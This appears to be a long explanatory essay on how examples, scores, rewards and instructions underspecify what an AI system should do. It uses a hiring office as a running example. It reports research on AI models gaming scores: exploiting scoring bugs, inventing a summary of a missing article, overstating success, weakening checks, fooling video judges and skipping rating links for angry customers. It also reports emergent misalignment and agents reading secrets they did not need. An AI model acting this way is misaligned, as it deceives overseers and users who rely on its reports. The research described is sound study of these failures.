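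Another reply is that learners have inductive biases. A learner that prefers short rules will choose plus, because quus needs an extra clause. That may well explain how people and machines arrive at addition, but it means that the choice of rule depends on the learner's bias as well as the examples. A third reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners that revise their guesses as examples keep arriving. Such a learner may eventually settle on the right rule and never change it again, but the examples so far are never enough to establish that it has.

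Kripke's answer is that 125 is correct because the community of people who add would not correct it. Barman and colleagues point out that other people correct a speaker continually, whereas a test compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past judgements. Kripke's answer also suits addition better than hiring. People who add will correct anyone who says 5, but when a manager names Ada, half of the other managers may agree and half may not, so hiring practice does not supply the missing standard.

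Barman and colleagues also tested models on addition, giving them an explicit rule to apply digit by digit. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those, so most of its right answers came from something other than the rule supplied. On 35-digit numbers it got 39 right, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 right to none. This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence. It doesn't show by itself that a model has learned a deviant rule, because a person adding 35-digit numbers by hand also makes slips. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026.

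### Passing the same test

Developers usually set aside some examples at random before training and use them afterwards to test the system. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on such a held-out test.

To show this, they trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on the ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated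 ones.

Copies with equal scores also gave different answers. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test photographs on average, and on 51% of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

The team found a similar pattern in a medical system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Two copies that differed only in a random number used in training made almost equally reliable predictions for the four types of camera in the training data, but not for a fifth type absent from it. A clinic with the fifth type would get a better or worse system by chance.

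Retraining is therefore a useful check. If every copy has the same fault, the cause is probably in the data or the method's biases. If the copies differ, the examples have left the matter open. An office could train ten copies of its screening system and see whether they disagree about this month's applicants. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because the copies can share a bias.

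A system can also show goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated 3D world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. The agent gains points for visiting the correct next sphere, loses points for visiting a wrong one, and can observe the points it has just received. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

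Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while its score fell, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the first case as goal misgeneralization, because there the agent kept its skills and used them for something nobody wanted.

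Points were awarded correctly throughout, and the agent never received any for following its partner. But as long as the partner was reliable, following it led to the same good results as visiting the spheres in order. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented this failure. Guessing what to vary is harder, because every training set holds countless things constant. Shah and colleagues suggest that an assistant that arranged someone's social life before 2020 might have learned to book restaurants rather than whatever the person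 preferred, and would have kept booking them during the pandemic.

### Which way trained behaviour spreads

Experiments in 2026 found that behaviour on new inputs was more regular than one might expect given how much the examples leave open, though it did not always follow the patterns people wanted.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in small mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Training an agent to find a red cross doesn't determine whether it should go to a black cross or a red ring, yet the agents' choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered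 more than colour. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the agents' behaviour depended on more than the current table of examples.

In language models the spread can be much wider. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples of insecure computer code. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

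Harmless-looking examples can have broad effects too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained models on either left-leaning or right-leaning answers to 200 dry economics questions, and found that the models leaned the same way on far-removed subjects. Training on HR-style replies had similar effects. They also found that showing a model the same examples in a prompt indicated which way it would shift, but that training made it more extreme.

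How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on, for example, unsafe medical advice, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers on medicine (*p*_in) and on another subject such as do-it-yourself repairs (*p*_out). The two rates followed roughly this line:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_in),

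where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. To take invented values, let α be −0.5 and β be 0.6. A model that is unsafe on 50% of medical questions will then be unsafe on about 31% of repair questions, and one that is unsafe on 84% will be unsafe on about 54%.

For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different developers. Changing the length of training or the size of each adjustment mostly moved a model along the line, so reducing the spread this way also weakened what the model learned about medicine. Training only the last few layers of the network flattened the line. The line fitted less closely when a model was left out of the calculation, particularly for unsafe answers, so it could give developers a rough forecast for a new model but not an exact one.

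This regularity suggests that how the models continue depends on something they share rather than on chance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as still contested, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. In that study, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the improvement depended on the length of the responses, a feature of the examples that nobody had meant to teach.

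### When the examples are wrong

The counting example assumed that every label was correct. Suppose the office marks 999 applications correctly and one wrongly. There are still 16,777,216 rules that fit the whole table, but the rule the office wants is no longer among them. Learning methods tolerate a few random mistakes because they can produce a rule that fits most of the table rather than all of it. A systematic mistake is more serious because a rule that reproduces it fits the table better than the right rule does, and adding more examples with the same mistake widens the gap.

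Amazon's résumé tool learned from data with this defect. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, cited people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages. They favoured verbs more common in men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat certain terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways.

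Rudner and Toner describe the training data as the résumés of past hires, but Dastin describes them as résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. If Dastin is right, the data specified something closer to "resembles the people who applied". Neither kind of data includes how well anyone did the job.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were sometimes almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

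A system can learn the wrong rule from examples even when every label is right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in those photographs, so a system that ignored them could have scored worse. But the marks would be missing from a new photograph of a lesion no doctor had examined.

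### Training data as design, test data as requirements

If data serve as a specification, engineers could choose them as deliberately as they would write a specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Engineers would first define the conditions the system will face and how well it must perform in each. They would then collect matching test data, and finally choose training data that enable the system to pass.

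In Kuwajima and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The car's classifier has to recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. Developers more often collect one body of data and divide it at random into training and test sets, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. An office that followed Kuwajima and colleagues would decide before training how many career changers or applicants from abroad, for example, the test data must include.

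This is an improvement, because someone has to say which inputs matter. But "requirements" is too strong a name. A requirement in Jackson's sense concerns the world, whereas a test set is another table of inputs and outputs, and a finite one. If the office tested its system on 20 of the 24 leftover applications and the system passed them all, 2^4 = 16 rules would still fit all the training and test examples.

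Some conditions don't fit naturally into a table of separate cases. By definition, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within six years can't be lower than the risk within five. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, used records from a large British health study to train several kinds of model to predict the risk for each period from one to ten years. Two of the methods, one of them neural networks, gave over 99% of patients predictions that broke the rule at least once, while two simpler methods did so for around 20%. Because the rule was known before any data was collected, designers can build it into the model instead of relying on the model to learn it from examples.

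### Whether the leftover freedom matters

An engineer might object that quus and the formula that yields 7004 are philosophers' inventions, and that a large model trained on vast amounts of human writing will usually continue a pattern as people would. On this view, the 16,777,216 rules exist in principle, but training reliably selects a sensible one.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models on the same worked solutions and found that stronger models learned procedures they could use in other subjects, while weaker ones mainly learned to write at length. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the apparent failure to generalize to training on instructions with fixed wording, and found that varying the wording largely fixed it. The share of cases left open can also be small. If all 1,024 applications are equally common,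 only 2.3% of applicants submit one of the 24 that the examples leave open.

The cases missing from an office's records tend to be unusual applicants, so a model trained on those records may make few errors, but make them about the same kinds of people. A model that interprets examples as a person would may also behave badly. Somebody who found a folder full of sabotaged code might well conclude that its author was malicious, and a model that drew the same conclusion and imitated the author would behave much as Betley and colleagues observed. This explanation of their results is speculative.

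Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They gave a model identical questions under two labels and rewarded correct answers under only one. Accuracy rose under that label and fell to zero under the other, although the model had been able to answer the same questions. The result shows that a model can succeed in training and fail completely on the same task elsewhere, but it doesn't indicate how often such failures arise naturally, because the researchers had prepared the model to behave this way.

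The engineer's view is most convincing for tasks where people agree on how to extend the examples to new cases, such as adding numbers or recognising traffic lights. It helps less with choosing among finalists for a job, where people disagree, so even a system that extends the examples as people would has to follow some people's judgment over others'.

One precaution, which Shah and colleagues discuss, is to keep several rules that fit the examples and refer a case to a person whenever the rules disagree. A system that kept all 16,777,216 rules would refer all 24 leftover applications, because the rules disagree about each of them. It has to keep a smaller selection, so the learning method's biases affect which disagreements it detects. Copies trained from different random seeds are easy to produce and can serve as a first selection. When they disagree about Ada and Ben, the manager can settle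 the case and add it to the table. But a manager who has never decided how much teamwork counts will have to decide then, and the system will next be trained on that decision as the right answer.

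## Scores and rewards in place of correct outputs

An office that marks old applications one at a time doesn't specify what to do with most future ones. It could instead write a score, which is a formula *u*(*x*, *y*) that gives every possible output *y* on input *x* a number, with higher numbers for better outputs, and have a system look for the output with the highest score. The manager then no longer has to name the right person for any pile of applications, but does have to provide a way to measure how good each choice would be.

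### From a score to a specification

A score induces a specification, in which *y* is acceptable for *x* when:

*u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *z*) for every possible output *z*.

If the score is a skills test result, the acceptable names for a pile are those with the highest score. An office that would be happy with several people could instead accept anyone who scores above a cut-off.

A score contains more information than the specification it induces, because it also ranks the outputs that fall short. Designers can use it to distinguish a near miss from a disaster, and a training procedure can use it to improve a system in small steps. The size of the numbers matters less, since doubling every score or adding 10 to each leaves the same outputs acceptable. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences that the numbers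 represent.

Scoring doesn't close the specification gap. Giving acceptable outputs 1 and all others 0 turns any specification that has an acceptable output for every input into a score, and a specification can be derived from any score. So if the manager's wishes settled the score, they would settle the specification too. Scoring replaces the question of who is best with the question of which score to use, which is also open but easier to overlook, because a formula produces a winner even when the manager can't choose between the finalists.

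### The reward hypothesis

Scores of 1 and 0 can express any such specification for a machine that reads one pile and returns one name. In reinforcement learning, the score is usually a total of rewards collected step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine this hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

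The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the present situation, called the state, and the action taken there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies. A reward expresses a set if all the policies in it earn the same expected total and every other policy earns less.

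A small example is enough to prove it. Suppose a system passes through two states, one after the other, and goes left or right in each. Its choice in the first state has no effect on what comes next. The designer wants it to go left once and right once, in either order. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rewards in the two states, with any discount for lateness already included in *r*₂. The four possible policies earn:

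- left then right: *r*₁(left) + *r*₂(right)
- right then left: *r*₁(right) + *r*₂(left)
- left then left: *r*₁(left) + *r*₂(left)
- right then right: *r*₁(right) + *r*₂(right)

The first two totals have the same sum as the last two, since both sums contain each of the four rewards once. Suppose the first two policies are both optimal and earn *M* each. The last two totals must then add up to 2*M*. Neither can be more than *M*, because *M* is the highest possible total, so both are exactly *M*. "Left then left" is therefore optimal too, although the designer doesn't want it.

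An office would have this problem if it hired one person in spring and another in autumn, and wanted one specialist and one all-rounder in either order. Rewards that depend on each hire separately cannot capture this preference. Including the first hire in the second state fixes this, because the autumn reward can then depend on it. An input-output specification has the same problem if its input is only the current pile of applications, and adding the first hire to the input fixes it.

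Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises. They drew random sets of policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setup some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities that require the acceptable policies to earn more reward than the others. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both.

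How serious the result is depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is one fixed policy with no randomness, a reward for it always exists. The designer can, for example, give a reward of 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies. Systems in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

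### What a goal must be like to fit a reward

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between lotteries over them. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, represents the preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
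- **Independence.** Mixing *A* and *B* with the same third prospect, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event and is never negative.

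The left-and-right task breaks the last condition because going right is better after left, and going left is better after right. A factor that is never negative can shrink or remove a difference, but it can't reverse it.

Completeness is a strong assumption to make about hiring. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that completeness excludes goals whose values can't be compared, and recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. If Ada and Ben are on a par in Chang's sense, no score can represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

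Independence fails for some ordinary budgets. Suppose an office wants the best performance it can get for an expected salary cost of at most £40,000. Plan A costs £40,000 and gives a performance of 60, plan B costs £50,000 and gives 80, and plan C costs £30,000 and gives 50. The office prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C has an expected cost of £40,000 and an expected performance of 65, while a coin toss between A and C gives only 55, so the office now prefers the mixture with B. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes from such reversals that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent this kind of goal.

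Researchers also dispute whether one number can stand for several aims. David Silver, Sutton and others argued in 2021 that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contests this. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only when the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them. That excludes giving one aim strict priority, or making the worst-served aim do as well as possible. A single reward also can't, in general, express caution about the total. A system that maximises expected reward will take an even chance of 11 or nothing over a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A single reward usually can't express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" either, because the instruction concerns what the system could do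 as well as what it does.

Other ways of stating objectives remove some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards made of several numbers can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 methods, including logical formulas about whole histories and "reward machines", which keep a small memory of what has happened. Several can each express a task that the others can't. The most expressive methods are probably too hard to optimise, so a designer has to choose one that suits the task.

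These limits matter most for systems that act over time. The hiring machine chooses once, from one pile, so its manager could express any settled wish as a score. The manager's difficulty is finding the right score, and the harm from a wrong one depends on how hard the system searches for high-scoring options.

### Picking the top scorer

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, about as good as the job knowledge tests discussed earlier. Suppose also that the score and quality are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant's expected quality is then 0.4 times their score. In a pool of 100 applicants, the highest score is about 2.5 on average, so the top scorer's average quality is about 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. The best applicant has a quality of about 2.5 on average.

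The top scorer is a good choice by ordinary standards, because someone one standard deviation above the mean is better than about 84% of applicants. But the score makes them look far better than that, and about one time in seven they are worse than the average applicant.

A larger pool raises the top scorer's expected quality but also widens the gap. The last column of the table changes one assumption by giving each applicant a one in 1,000 chance of having seen the test answers. Applicants who have seen them outscore everyone else but are of average quality.

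| Applicants | Quality of the truly best | Quality of the top scorer | Top scorer, with leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 0.00 |

If the scores contain only random errors, picking the top scorer from 10,000 people is about as good as picking the best person from ten. The office does much worse than if it could identify the best of the 10,000, but a wider search still helps. If the answers have leaked, a wider search helps at first and then does harm, because a large pool almost certainly contains somebody who has seen them. The office would hardly notice the leak in a small trial.

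A learned system can search far more than 10,000 possible behaviours. If even a few score highly for the wrong reason, the system may well find one.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the roughly 60 cases they had collected, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, so that the bottom face was on top, instead of stacking it on the blue one.

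The score induced a specification that was too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions. The researchers add that a weak learning algorithm may never discover the loophole, so better algorithms make an accurate specification more important.

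According to *SpecBench* (2026), Joar Skalse and others proved in 2022 that almost no proxy is "unhackable", meaning that no behaviour can score better on the proxy while making the true objective worse. A particular system may not find such behaviour, even where it exists.

Language models do game scores. METR, which tests AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's results for different prompts. The rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt, 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when it asked the model not to "reward hack",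 another name for gaming a score.

Models also game scores on tasks other than programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, and tested models mostly from 2025. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model had information that a program would check only whether the answer was in the right format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article. Every model tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings.

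Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training consists of coding problems, so this fits the idea that models learn gaming from flawed scores in training. But the later models were also better at getting far enough into a task to game it.

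Further training on the same score may not help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small text-based worlds with a score they could observe and a hidden one for safe behaviour. The models often did well on the observable score but badly on the hidden one. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before trying the safe one.

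Gaming can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate how many hours of human work a task can involve before the model completes it only half the time. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

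More capable models don't clearly game more often. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes attempted to break the rules, with no clear trend as capability increased. It suggests that the details of training matter as well as ability. Rogero finds that other studies disagree, and that *SpecBench* recorded less gaming from more capable models. Most of this evidence comes from tests, some designed to tempt the model. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions, nearly 2% of which contained severe cases of a model overstating its success or weakening checks on its work. That rate is much lower than in the tests, but still high for people who rely on such systems every day.

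### Learning a score from comparisons

Designers who can't write a good score can train a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, as in the backflip experiment. The model gives each output *y* a number *r*(*y*), and a common formula turns the numbers into predictions:

P(a person prefers *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))).

If the two numbers are equal, the model predicts an even split. If *y*'s number is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose *y* 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The trained model, called a reward model, can score outputs that nobody has compared.

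This method lets people contribute judgements that they couldn't put into a formula. A manager who has never thought about weights may still know that Cho is better than both Ada and Ben. If the manager's score is a weighted sum, those two answers place the weight of skill between about 0.52 and 0.58, but a new pair of applicants could still come out in one order at 0.53 and in the other at 0.57. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes the same result for scores with many terms, where fitting the weights to people's preferences leaves a region of weights that agree with every answer.

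A reward model encodes the judgement of the people who made the comparisons, and it can hide their disagreements. Suppose 60% of managers prefer Ada to Ben. The model scores Ada about 0.4 higher, and a system that always picks the higher score chooses Ada every time, so the other 40% have no influence on the choice. The data would look the same if every manager were undecided and leaned slightly towards Ada, so the designers can't tell from it whether the system is overruling a minority.

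Scores can't represent some disagreements. One example is the earlier case of three managers whose majority preferences form a cycle. If the model learns from all their comparisons in equal numbers, the best fit gives the three finalists the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although two of the three managers favour the same person in each pair.

### Rubrics marked by a model

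A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each. Another language model checks the output against the criteria and adds up the points for those it meets. An office might give three points for having led a similar project and two for explaining it clearly. The manager can read and change a rubric, unlike the parameters of a reward model.

The total depends on the criteria and points the rubric's writer chooses and on what the marking model counts as a clear explanation. Narrow criteria, such as "has used this software for two years", leave little room for interpretation but miss much of what the office cares about. A broad criterion, such as "shows good judgement", may cover more of it, but it leaves the meaning of good judgement to the marking model, so most of the specification gap remains.

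A model can match human markers quite well on ordinary cases. In the hiring dataset described earlier, a language model agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other. *SpecBench* also cites a study in which models that judged code detected gaming better than an extra set of tests did. But an agreement rate, like the correlation of 0.4, is measured over a whole pool of outputs. A system that searches for high marks will tend to find the outputs that the marker overrates, and these may be too rare to affect the agreement rate.

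A score can also favour a feature that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, the habit also spread to answers produced without the Nerdy instruction, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion even though the reward applied only to answers with it.

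### When judging is easier than specifying

People can often recognise a good result that they can't define, and Krakovna and colleagues give this as a reason to learn rewards from human feedback. Human feedback works well for a backflip, because everything that matters is visible in a short video. It would also have helped with the Lego blocks, since anyone watching would have seen that the red block was upside down on the table.

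The advantage depends on what the judge can see. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' cases, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The judges knew what grasping was, but the video did not show whether it had happened.

A system may also influence who judges it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a customer service setting in which the model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. They tested whether it would leave out the link more often when the customer was angry. A model that did so could get an excellent average rating even if every rating was sincere.

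A backflip is over in a second, but a new employee's first review comes a year later, and rejected applicants never get one. On the day of the decision, a hiring manager comparing two applicants has only their files to judge, as was the case before anyone suggested using a machine. A manager who hasn't decided how to weigh the criteria will still pick an applicant, but the choice may depend on mood or on which file was on top.

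More feedback can correct a bad score once somebody notices the fault. OpenAI's staff and users noticed the goblins because the word is rare and funny, and OpenAI then removed the reward responsible. If a hiring score slightly favoured one style of cover letter, the fault would be much harder to notice, because each person selected would look like a reasonable choice.

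## Giving the high-level instruction to a language model

The manager could give the pile to a language model and type "choose the best candidate" instead of labelling examples or designing a score. One argument for this is that language models have made specifications unnecessary. Older programs did exactly what their code stated, so programmers had to state everything. A language model has learned what people usually mean from a vast amount of human writing, so a sentence should be enough.

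This argument combines three separate abilities: understanding an instruction, choosing one reasonable reading of it, and acting on that reading every time. Suppose each reasonable reading has its own relation *S*ᵣ. Understanding the instruction means identifying the reasonable readings. Acting on the chosen reading every time means returning, for every input, an output that satisfies its *S*ᵣ. A model can identify both readings of "remove duplicates" without choosing either, and it can switch between them from one use to the next.

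Suppose a model receives a pile containing only Ada and Ben, and picks Ada. If it is weighing skill against teamwork, the weight on skill must be above 0.56. The next pile contains only Ben and Cho, and the model picks Ben, which requires a weight on skill below 0.52. No single weight produces both choices, but anyone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because a sensible manager could have made either one.

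A model can also understand an instruction and not follow it. The models that gamed METR's tests knew that users didn't want them to.

### Instructions and intentions

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a system that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got what he asked for instead of what he wanted. Gabriel calls this the instruction-intention gap. He writes that closing it may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Language models have since closed much of the gap for everyday requests.

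But an intention can itself be incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans, which people typically leave partial and fill in later. The manager has never decided how much weight to give skill, so even a model that could read the manager's mind would not find an answer there. The specification gap therefore has two parts in this case, and understanding language helps with the first, between the instruction and the intention, but not with the second, between the intention and a statement that settles which names are acceptable.

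When the manager's intention doesn't cover a case, the system has to draw on something else. It could infer the manager's preferences from past choices, but Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that people often choose badly. It could instead do what the manager would want if rational and fully informed, what is objectively in the manager's interest, or what moral values require. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these. *How to specify an alignment target* suggests that a request really means "do this thing, but in the context of my broader values". On this view, a system can handle unusual cases only by referring to those values.

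Broader values rule out some choices. A manager who cares about fairness doesn't want the model to reject people for their surnames, even though surnames aren't in the instruction. But caring about fairness doesn't determine how many points of teamwork make up for a point of skill.

Extra context may help more than better understanding. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which arises when the words and the context together don't determine what the user wants done. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. If the office keeps a note saying that skill counts for 55%, a model that can open the note has the information it needs. A defender of the original argument could say that most gaps are like this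 and that the missing information is usually somewhere in the manager's emails.

If there is no such note, a model that names someone without asking has acted on one plausible reading. She and her colleagues count this as a kind of misalignment even when the reading is possible. In their example, a user asks an assistant to "handle" a request, and the assistant pays some overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to reject the request, or only to hear about it.

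### What agents do when part of the task is missing

Several experiments in 2026 tested what agents do when people leave things out of their instructions. Agents are language models that carry out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A program called a harness gives the model information and runs the actions it selects.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on 48 practical tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task had seven versions. One stated the goal, the context and the constraints in full, and each of the other six blurred or removed one of the three. In one task, the full goal was to count the lines in a file. The blurred goal was to produce a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file but not what to produce. Each model attempted every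 version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Version | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
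| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, making the goal vague or removing it cut task completion by 57.2 percentage points. Doing the same to the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the context was unclear, agents finished about a third as many tasks as they did with full information and processed about 62% more text, probably because they were searching for the right source.

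The compliance figures don't measure disobedience, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against constraints that nobody had given them. Some tool descriptions also differed in the unclear versions. In one task, the full version labelled two files as private or secret, while an unclear version presented them as related to validation. The experiment shows that agents seldom work out missing rules and seldom stop, but it doesn't show that they ignore rules.

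An agent's finished work may not show that it misbehaved during the task. On the access-log task, one model wrote twelve identical reports, some of them after reading secret material it didn't need. A specification that covered only the report would accept all twelve. To distinguish the runs in which the model read that material, the output in the relation *S* has to include every action the agent takes during the task.

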